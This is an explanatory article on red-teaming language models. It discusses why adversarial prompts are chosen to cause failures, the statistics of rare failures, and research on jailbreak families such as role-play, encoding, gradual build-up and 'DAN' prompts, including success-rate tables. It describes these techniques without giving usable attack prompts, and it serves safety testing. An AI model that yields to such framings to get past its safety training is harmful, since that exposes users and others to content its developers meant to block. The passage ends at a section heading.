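# Why red-team prompts for AI models are built to cause failures, not to look natural

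## What red-team prompts are and how they differ from ordinary test prompts

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an opponent would. Soldiers and computer-security specialists used it before developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted it in the early 2020s. These developers now routinely use it to check models for unsafe behaviour. The tester sends the model an adversarial prompt, an input written or searched for because it is likely to make the model break its rules, and then checks whether the reply is one the developer meant to prevent.

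Many adversarial prompts read oddly. Some cast the model as a character in a story, some build up to a request over a long conversation, some are written in code, and some reuse a trick that has worked before. Few ordinary users write this way, which raises the question of how these failures are relevant to the product people use. The answer depends partly on how a model comes to refuse requests.

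### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer begins with a safety policy, a written statement of what the product must not output. In Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, every point of that policy needs a safeguard, and testing covers the ways those safeguards could fail. Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely.

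*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains a chat model to apply its safety policies. The developers take a prompt on a topic such as privacy or crime, attach the relevant part of the policy, and have a model use it to reason its way to an answer. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The chat model then trains on the original prompt and the remaining answer, without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

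OpenAI trained o3 and other earlier models to sort requests by apparent intent, complying with the acceptable ones and refusing the rest. For GPT-5, in 2025, it instead scored each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward at *h* × *s*, so a seriously unsafe answer gets nothing and a bare refusal gets little. OpenAI made the change because the earlier training let wording determine whether a model complied, which also matters for red teaming. Yuan and colleagues show o3 fully answering a terse technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refusing a slightly more suspicious wording of it. Both versions made the same base request, meaning the harmful request itself before any framing or encoding.

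A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that exploits gaps of this sort to get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), almost all state-of-the-art models undergo adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### How a judge produces a score

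A judge decides whether each reply is a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written instructions. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

An attack success rate is easy to calculate, but judging which attacks succeeded is hard. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, writes a joke headline about a car that runs on pizza and adds that the story is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this reply as a successful attack, though a human reader may well conclude that it could not hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 replies, which came from one attack on two models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending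 on the judge and the model, while one of the researchers, labelling by hand, got 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the replies were judged, and rates from different studies are even harder to compare.

### Sampling what users send, or selecting what causes failure

One way to choose prompts for a test is to draw a usage sample, a set of prompts taken from what users send or built to resemble it. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their models on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production data, with four answers to each. A usage sample shows how a model behaves on the requests it actually receives, but it is likely to miss failures that users seldom provoke.

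Red-teamers instead pick prompts for their chance of causing a failure. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. They describe practitioners as designing prompts to provoke failures, whereas most other data work captures what people do of their own accord. Twenty of the 22 thought of the task as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about attack success rate and coverage (how much of the range of harms and input types a test has probed). Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only a few worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic practice than about practice inside the large laboratories.

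Red-team prompts differ from ordinary test prompts in how they are selected, regardless of where the text comes from. One interviewee took real conversations between people and chatbots, filtered them for hostile prompts, and kept those that had drawn harmful replies. Real users had written every prompt, but the set was still adversarial because it no longer reflected how often people send such prompts.

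Google's guide draws the same distinction. For a standard evaluation, a developer designs the test set to match the data the model will encounter in the product. For an adversarial test, the developer selects inputs that could elicit problematic output, to learn how the model behaves on edge cases and on inputs unlike its usual ones. Taken alone, this would endorse unnatural prompts, but the guide goes on to qualify it.

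Google recommends that developers write a small "seed" set by hand, with a few dozen examples per category, and then expand it with software. The seeds should aim at a policy violation and be "as similar as possible to what the system would encounter in production". Because safety features are likely to catch highly toxic language, Google advises creative phrasing and what it calls implicitly adversarial queries, which may seem innocuous but touch on a sensitive subject such as health or religion.

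These instructions are compatible up to a point. The advice to use innocuous phrasing is meant to make prompts more effective, since crude ones get caught. A tester who cares only about finding failures can accept that even if the prompts aren't realistic. But Google gives no separate reason for its advice about similarity to production. Taken strictly, that advice would keep encoded text out of the seed set of any product whose users write plain sentences, even though Google wants to know how the model behaves on unusual inputs of this kind.

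### Three meanings of "natural"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "natural", which can mean that a prompt reads fluently, is typical of what users send, or looks innocent. People who ask for natural prompts often have only one of these meanings in mind.

A prompt can be fluent, typical of what users write, or innocent-looking, and it can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose an online bookshop has told its chatbot never to give away the endings of detective novels. A customer writes, "I intend to spoil this novel for my entire reading group, so kindly tell me who the murderer is." The message is fluent, but it doesn't look innocent, and it isn't typical because hardly anyone announces such a plan. A misspelled demand for the killer's name, typed quickly on a phone, would be typical but not fluent. A polite question about which characters sit down to dinner in the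 last chapter would be fluent and look innocent, and the answer might reveal the murderer by omission, but almost nobody would think of sending it.

Fidelity measures how closely test prompts resemble those of real users, and a natural-looking prompt is one that could pass for an ordinary user's message. Both depend on how typical a prompt is. Fluency is a poor stand-in for either, because people often don't type fluently and a fluent prompt can still be unusual. The pyrotechnics question that got past o3, for example, was readable and gave no sign of ill intent, but it was hardly an everyday message.

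Red-team prompts do not have to look natural, but testers can still write fluent, innocent-seeming prompts rather than gibberish, and often should, because they work. Testers just do not reject a prompt merely because an ordinary user would not have sent it.

### Four kinds of prompt and a published taxonomy

Many of the unnatural-looking prompts in red teaming fall into four kinds. A role-play framing puts the base request inside a character or a story. A multi-turn build-up starts with harmless messages and works toward the base request over several exchanges. An encoded request uses a cipher, altered spelling or a different language so that the text no longer resembles what the model learned to refuse. A prompt aimed at a known weakness reuses or adapts an input that has already caused failures.

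In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they work on the model. They applied the scheme to 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Each student had two hours, and the attacks succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%).

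| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or steadily worsening content | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or an invented setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or applies pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
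| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the surface of the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| *Outside the seven:* automatic attacks | Relies on triggers that earlier automated searches discovered | 51 | 23.5% |
| *Outside the seven:* no technique | Makes the base request directly | 110 | 6.4% |

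Role-play belongs to the impersonation family and encoded requests to the encoding family. The gradual build-up falls under data poisoning, a confusing label because the attacker poisons the conversation, not the training data. Known weaknesses have no family of their own, since the seven families classify prompts by what they do, not by where the tester got them. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on ready-made automatic triggers in a separate category, while well-known human-written prompts, such as the "DAN" prompts that circulate online, combine fictional framing with goal conflict.

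The success rates don't isolate the effect of each family of techniques, because most conversations used several techniques at once and so count in several rows. The rates also come from attacks on a single small model. Still, a direct request worked about half as often as the average attack, and recycled triggers worked best, though in only 12 of 51 conversations.

### Origins of the practice

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the United States military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling the behaviour of the Soviet Union; a "blue team" stood for the American side. Computer security adopted the idea and its central question of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Security specialists call the answer a threat model. Feffer and colleagues found that AI red-teaming exercises differed in purpose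 and method and did not always specify a threat model.

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within 16 hours after hostile users got it to produce racist and sexual messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from this case. They argued that too many inputs can cause harmful output for human testers to find them all before release, and they proposed having a language model write the tests.

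The researchers tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model. Another instance of Gopher wrote half a million opening questions, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every question that drew an offensive reply. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became much less varied. By then 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the model had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

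Perez and colleagues required well-formed prompts, reasoning that these would represent failures users may meet. This ruled out the nonsense strings that some automated searches produce. Fluent prompts still caused many failures in a 2022 chatbot, including offensive replies to inoffensive questions. The experiment could not show what the excluded strings would have added.

Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the results of a large manual effort at the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a range of models and try to make them behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. They told the workers to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. The workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful, but when other people reviewed a sample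 of the transcripts, their agreement on what counted as success was poor to fair.

Around 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. Some workers, whose pay depended on how many tasks they finished, filled in the same template repeatedly. A few Anthropic employees found through informal testing that role-play attacks worked, but none of the nearly 39,000 attempts in the public dataset used them.

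Anthropic had earlier found that showing a model sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made its output less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts that other researchers had collected from web text. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that the same measure made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers. They suggested that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people trying to make the model fail.

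## Why samples of ordinary use miss rare and deliberate failures

A sample of ordinary use will probably miss a failure that users rarely trigger, unless the sample is impractically large. It will also miss failures that ordinary users never trigger but an attacker would look for.

### An invented example

Suppose the online bookshop's chatbot, which must not give away the endings of detective novels, now receives 10 million prompts a day. One prompt in 10,000 is written as a crossword clue, and the chatbot gives away an ending in response to 10% of those. It never gives away an ending in response to any other prompt. These numbers are invented.

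The overall failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000, which still comes to about 100 spoiled novels a day.

A tester who draws 3,000 prompts at random will probably miss the flaw. If each prompt fails with probability *p*, it passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

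With *p* = 0.00001 and *n* = 3,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 3%. The chance that the sample contains no crossword clues at all is 74%. If a tester suspects crossword clues and writes 30 of them, *p* is 0.1 and the chance of seeing a failure is 96%.

| Prompts in the test | Number | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from use | 3,000 | 3% |
| Drawn at random from use | 30,000 | 26% |
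| Drawn at random from use | 300,000 | 95% |
| Crossword clues only | 10 | 65% |
| Crossword clues only | 30 | 96% |

This comparison overstates the targeted tester's advantage, because the tester first had to suspect crossword clues. But 3,000 prompts are enough to test 100 different suspicions with 30 prompts each. If crossword clues are among them, the tester has a 96% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 3% for a random sample of the same size.

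### How much a clean result rules out

The random test of 3,000 prompts will find nothing 97 times in 100. To see how high the failure rate could still be, the tester can calculate the rate *p* at which *n* prompts would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

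If 3,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that handles 10 million prompts a day could therefore give away the plot of a novel 10,000 times a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the test.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) make the same calculation for a much larger sample in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from a public dataset. In a sample of that size, a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

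Developers can draw larger samples because they hold the records of their own products. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. It does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample this large could probably catch the crossword flaw, so the bookshop's problem is partly its budget. But OpenAI adds that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million (the formula gives it about a 10% chance), and that red teaming is therefore still necessary.

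Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more prompts than catching one example. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size would take about 10 million random prompts, a full day of the imaginary bookshop's traffic.

### The failure rate an attacker faces

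The rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to a prompt picked at random from everything customers send. But someone who wants to extract endings and has heard about the trick sends only crossword clues, each with a 10% chance of success. By the same formula, they have a 52% chance of at least one success after seven tries and a 90% chance after 22. A score for one attempt can therefore differ greatly from a score for the best of many.

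These figures assume that the tries are independent. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so every clue may have a one-in-ten chance of working each time, and an attacker could keep resending the same one. But the 10% could also mean that one clue in ten always works and the others never do. An attacker whose clue failed would then have to write new ones. Likewise, a tester who tries 30 slight rewordings of one clue may learn little more than from a single trial. Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, or less often if the bookshop blocks their account after the fifth attempt.

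There is evidence of both patterns in real models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent models the same query repeatedly and measured how often it produced a given unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that the model usually refused still had a small chance of producing the behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested arithmetic problems and found failures that recurred on the same few inputs even when they took a majority vote over many answers.

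When queries differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, each has its own probability *pᵢ*, and the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of (1 − *pᵢ*) over all the queries. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They found that it could be high even when no individual query had a high chance of causing a failure, so an attacker with enough attempts does not need a reliable jailbreak.

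Now suppose that no customer has ever sent the chatbot a crossword clue. A usage sample will contain none, however large it is, and as it grows, the rule of three will give an upper bound on the failure rate in use that falls towards zero. That bound would be correct, but the first attacker to think of crossword clues would still succeed 10% of the time. A larger usage sample can help reveal rare failures in existing use, but not failures that occur only when somebody deliberately sends an unusual input.

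### Searching for failures directly

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a tester gains by choosing the inputs. It studied two kinds of simulated agents, which are programs trained to act in a virtual environment. One kind drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body on its feet. Each test began with a starting condition, either the shape of the track or the body's initial pose.

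The ordinary method drew starting conditions at random until the agent failed. The researchers compared it with a search guided by a second program, which they trained to predict how likely a starting condition was to lead to failure. This program was hard to train because the finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, which left few failures to learn from. The researchers therefore used records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same agents, assuming that these failed more often but in related ways. The guided search drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, then ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

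For the typical driving agent, random testing needed 1,000 runs on average to find a crash, while guided search needed five. For the typical humanoid agent, random testing needed 110,000 runs to find a fall, while guided search needed 33. Across five agents of each kind, guided search reduced the number of runs by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for humanoids. A tester using random runs would have needed over 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the typical humanoid agent fall even once, which is more than the researchers had used to train it.

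Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and by the end of random testing 36 of them had not fallen once, so the tester could not rank those 36. Guided testing soon exposed the weak versions and led the researchers to choose one that was over three times more robust.

A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This typically found a humanoid failure about ten times faster than random testing. However, it found none in one humanoid agent that had learned to handle all of its old failures but still had others. It did not help with the driving agents.

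The fastest way to find a failure can be a very narrow search. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester who knew every input's failure probability, and wanted one failure as soon as possible, should run the riskiest input repeatedly. Perez and colleagues' question-writing model moved toward this kind of narrow search when most of its questions came to be about invisibility. Narrow searches are an efficient way to prove that a flaw exists, but they give poor coverage.

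The researchers limited the search to the range of starting conditions on which the agents had trained, so random testing could have drawn every track and pose. The experiment therefore shows that selecting inputs is useful, but not that unnatural inputs are. The case for unnatural prompts also depends on attackers being free to send things that ordinary users do not.

Kim and colleagues give a reason to expect selection to work on language models too. They took templates for school maths problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and looked at which versions three small models got wrong. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors were on versions containing the fraction 2/7. In two other pairings of model and problem, a single value appeared in 81% and 86% of the errors. When failures cluster like this, a tester who finds one has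 a good idea where to look for more. Maths errors are not safety failures, though, and the researchers left out pairings with too few errors to study.

### A comparison with software testing

Software engineers have long used both approaches. In testing by expected use, they list what people do with a program, estimate how often each use occurs, and choose tests in those proportions. In fuzz testing, an automated tool feeds the program many random or deliberately damaged inputs, and the engineers investigate any that make it crash.

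A test of a photo viewer based on expected use would mostly open ordinary pictures, and its crash rate would estimate how often the program will crash for customers. A fuzz test might include a damaged file whose header gives an impossible width, which no camera would produce. If that file crashes the program, the engineers take the crash seriously even though the file looks odd, because an attacker could build one like it and email it to a victim. But if the program crashes on a tenth of the damaged files, they don't conclude that it crashes on a tenth of all pictures.

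Red-team prompts do much the same job as the damaged files, but someone or something has to judge whether a chatbot's response is a failure, whereas a crash is usually easy to recognise. A conventional program will also often crash again on the same file, which lets an engineer repair the fault and check the repair. A chatbot may fail on a prompt once and then refuse it several times.

### Turning a targeted result into a rate in use

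A tester can sometimes recover the rate in ordinary use from a test that selected its prompts. In the bookshop example, the calculation is simple: a 10% failure rate on crossword clues, multiplied by their 1-in-10,000 share of traffic, gives 1 in 100,000. The general method is importance sampling, in which the tester counts each failure in proportion to how common its prompt is in use compared with the test. If *P*(*x*) is the frequency of prompt *x* in use, *Q*(*x*) its frequency in the test and *f*(*x*) equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is the average of:

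*f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

Suppose the bookshop's tester runs 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are crossword clues and 500 come at random from all other traffic. Clues are 5,000 times as common in this test as in ordinary use, so each failure on a clue counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 50 clues fail, so the weighted total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 prompts, which is again 1 in 100,000.

Uesato and colleagues counted the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% reliability. Weighted testing took 750 runs for the driving agent and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing took 11,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the total rate has to include every kind of failure, even those that are harder to provoke. Kim and colleagues used a similar method on their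 maths problems and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random testing.

Both teams knew *P*, the frequency of every input, because they had built the source of the inputs. Nobody knows these frequencies for the prompts that people will send to a chatbot. If crossword clues make up 1 in 1,000 prompts instead of 1 in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times higher, but the tester's results look the same. The bookshop could estimate the share from its logs, but only for types of prompt that someone has already sent and that the tester knows to count.

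Weighting also works badly for flaws that the tester did not suspect. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains that when a test seldom includes inputs that matter in use, the few failures it finds there carry very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. In the bookshop's test, a failure among the 500 ordinary prompts would count 10,000 times as much as a failure on a crossword clue. One such failure would raise the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. If there were none, the estimate would look precise, but by the rule of three the failure rate on ordinary prompts could still be as high as 0.6%.

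Attackers also change *P*. If the crossword trick spreads online and clues rise to 1 in 100 prompts, the chatbot will spoil 10,000 novels a day instead of 100, with no change to the model. The tester's finding that clues work 10% of the time would still be correct, but the estimated rate in use would be 100 times too low.

Prompts selected for difficulty can be poor predictors of failures in ordinary use when nobody knows how much weight to give each prompt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's method of simulating ordinary ChatGPT use with the company's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulated conversations predicted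 the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, little better than chance. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

The usage sample was therefore clearly better for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a fairly common failure. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of their method could deal with rarer failures by skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew. They warn that this may not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations do not bring out.

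The correction is more reliable when the tester fixes the prompt and skews the model's replies, because the weights can be calculated from the probability the model assigns to each reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply to each request in a benchmark of harmful requests. Its estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request mostly match those from 10,000 unweighted ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, without a separate skewed source of replies, and periodically moves the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. These methods help measure an attacker's chance of success per try on a given prompt, but not how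 often anyone will send that prompt.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had occurred. They used the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries, meaning each query's chance of producing the failure. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of the probability that only one query in 100 exceeds and the probability that only one in 1,000 exceeds. If these top values rise regularly as the number of queries grows, a tester can extend the trend to estimate the value for a one-in-100,000 query without having seen one.

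The researchers converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method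 that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

To save computation, the researchers made most of these forecasts about the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete replies and checked them for a telling keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts 75% of the time.

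A forecast with a margin of a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is still much more informative than treating a clean test as proof of safety. Its main limitation is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. In the bookshop example, a sample with no crossword clues would give the method nothing to extrapolate from.

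The researchers mention deliberate searching as an alternative, but note that it can turn up behaviour too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss a behaviour altogether by looking among the wrong kinds of input. A red team runs both risks, so the list of failures it finds is not a forecast of what will happen in practice or proof that no other failures exist.

### Usage samples go out of date

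Even a very large usage sample reflects the period when it was collected. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the prompts by date, location and type of user, then compared sets using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Randomly drawn sets scored 0.96 on average. Sets from different periods scored only 0.54, though the collection covers little more than a year, and sets from different places scored 0.05. In the examples they read, later prompts tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual.

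To test whether the change affected performance, they trained three small base models on each of 27 sets of prompts and replies, which made 81 models. They evaluated these on 57,600 prompts from other periods, places or user groups. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model whose training data matched the evaluation prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A model can lose a comparison by a small margin, so this figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers were.

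Time alone had a much weaker effect. Models with older training data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, with the rest tied, whereas the comparisons across places and user groups produced about 88% losses and 1 or 2% wins. The time comparison may understate the effect because the rival had trained on all the data up to the month in question, including the older model's period. The study measured the general quality of answers, not safety, so the more relevant finding for red teaming is how much the prompts changed within about a year.

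Sheahan and Carroll tested how such ageing affects safety measurements. They used 100,000 conversations, also from WildChat, to predict failure rates in ChatGPT traffic that was two to three years newer. For recent GPT-5 models, the predictions were within about a factor of three of the true rates on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, in which the model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. People rarely used chatbots that way in 2023, so the old conversations contain few situations in which those failures could occur.

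## Role-play framings and why safety training gives way to them

A role-play framing surrounds the base request with a character, a story or a claimed job. The request, including its harmful part, stays readable, so it is not obvious why the framing should undo a refusal. *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gives a prominent explanation, which traces jailbreaks of all kinds to how developers train chat models.

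### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse some requests. Wei and colleagues argue that these lessons conflict, a problem they call competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing improbable text.

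One example is a prompt that tells the model to open its reply with enthusiastic agreement. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, and a cheerful opening is harmless, so the model writes it. The model then has to continue from that opening. In the writing it learned from, people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

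Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests written in an encoding that its safety training had probably never included.

A developer can narrow a mismatch by adding safety examples of the missing kind, but Wei and colleagues doubt that extra data would remove the conflict between objectives. The training method on which OpenAI based GPT-4, for instance, penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so safety always had to compete with that penalty.

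### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tried about 30 prompt designs on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tested the designs with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which the companies had already used to inform safety training. They read the replies themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was accurate or useful.

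To test competing objectives, they changed the one detail that was supposed to matter and kept the rest of the prompt.

| Prompt design | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids the usual language of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encourages that language instead | 0% | 0% |
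| Most effective ready-made role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several techniques | 94% | 81% |

The GPT-4 results matched the explanation's prediction, but the sample was small. Of 32 requests, an enthusiastic opening succeeded on seven and a greeting on two. The evidence for mismatched generalisation came partly from comparing models. The weakness appeared only in GPT-4, which could understand the encoded requests and answered about a third of them, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not make sense of them.

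Four of the prompts came from a website where people shared jailbreaks, and all four relied on role-play. The best worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Claude v1.3, three never worked and one worked 9% of the time. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude also refused a harmless test question in the same role-play frames. But that training did little against other techniques, at least one of which got Claude to answer each of the 32 requests.

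Newer models replaced these three long ago, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The explanations were less certain than the rates because the researchers could not inspect the training data or internal workings of commercial models, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Under role-play, a model might answer a harmful request because the frame keeps it from detecting the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined four small open models to find out which happens. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then compared the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads.

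Let *r* be the average state for plain harmful requests minus the average for their harmless partners, and let *d* be the same difference when both requests sit inside a role-play frame. The researchers' score is essentially:

(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the frame leaves the harmful–harmless difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means it leaves none. The researchers calculated this score at the words of the request and again just before the model begins its reply.

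The analysis of three of the models covered requests that they refused without a frame but not with one. With the frame, the score in the later layers was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but it fell to between 0.09 and 0.14 just before the reply. When a model refused despite the frame, the score just before the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models had therefore kept most of the information that the request was harmful, but little of it remained where the answer began.

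Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the model's internal states just before the reply, without changing the prompt. In one set of tests, they shifted the states towards those the model had without the scenario part of the frame. On requests held back for testing, harmful answers fell by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the edit was imprecise, since it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

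These measurements make it less likely that role-play works by hiding the harm from the model. They are harder to reconcile with a remark in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), which says attacks succeed because systems no longer recognise the reframed request. But Maple and colleagues measured only replies, and their remark covers other techniques as well as role-play.

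The result fits competing objectives, since the instructions in the frame could outweigh a harm signal that is still present. But it doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation. Safety training may have taught the model to turn that signal into a refusal when a request stands alone, but not when it appears in a military briefing. For role-play, the two explanations may describe the same gap.

Other researchers have kept both ideas without treating them as settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by the kinds of language each training stage covers, and says the reasons for particular failures are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually as evidence of mismatched generalisation. Combined attacks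 were also the strongest in 2023, but they are an imperfect test of mismatched generalisation because combining techniques can also add instructions that compete with refusal.

### What personas, stories and claimed purposes add

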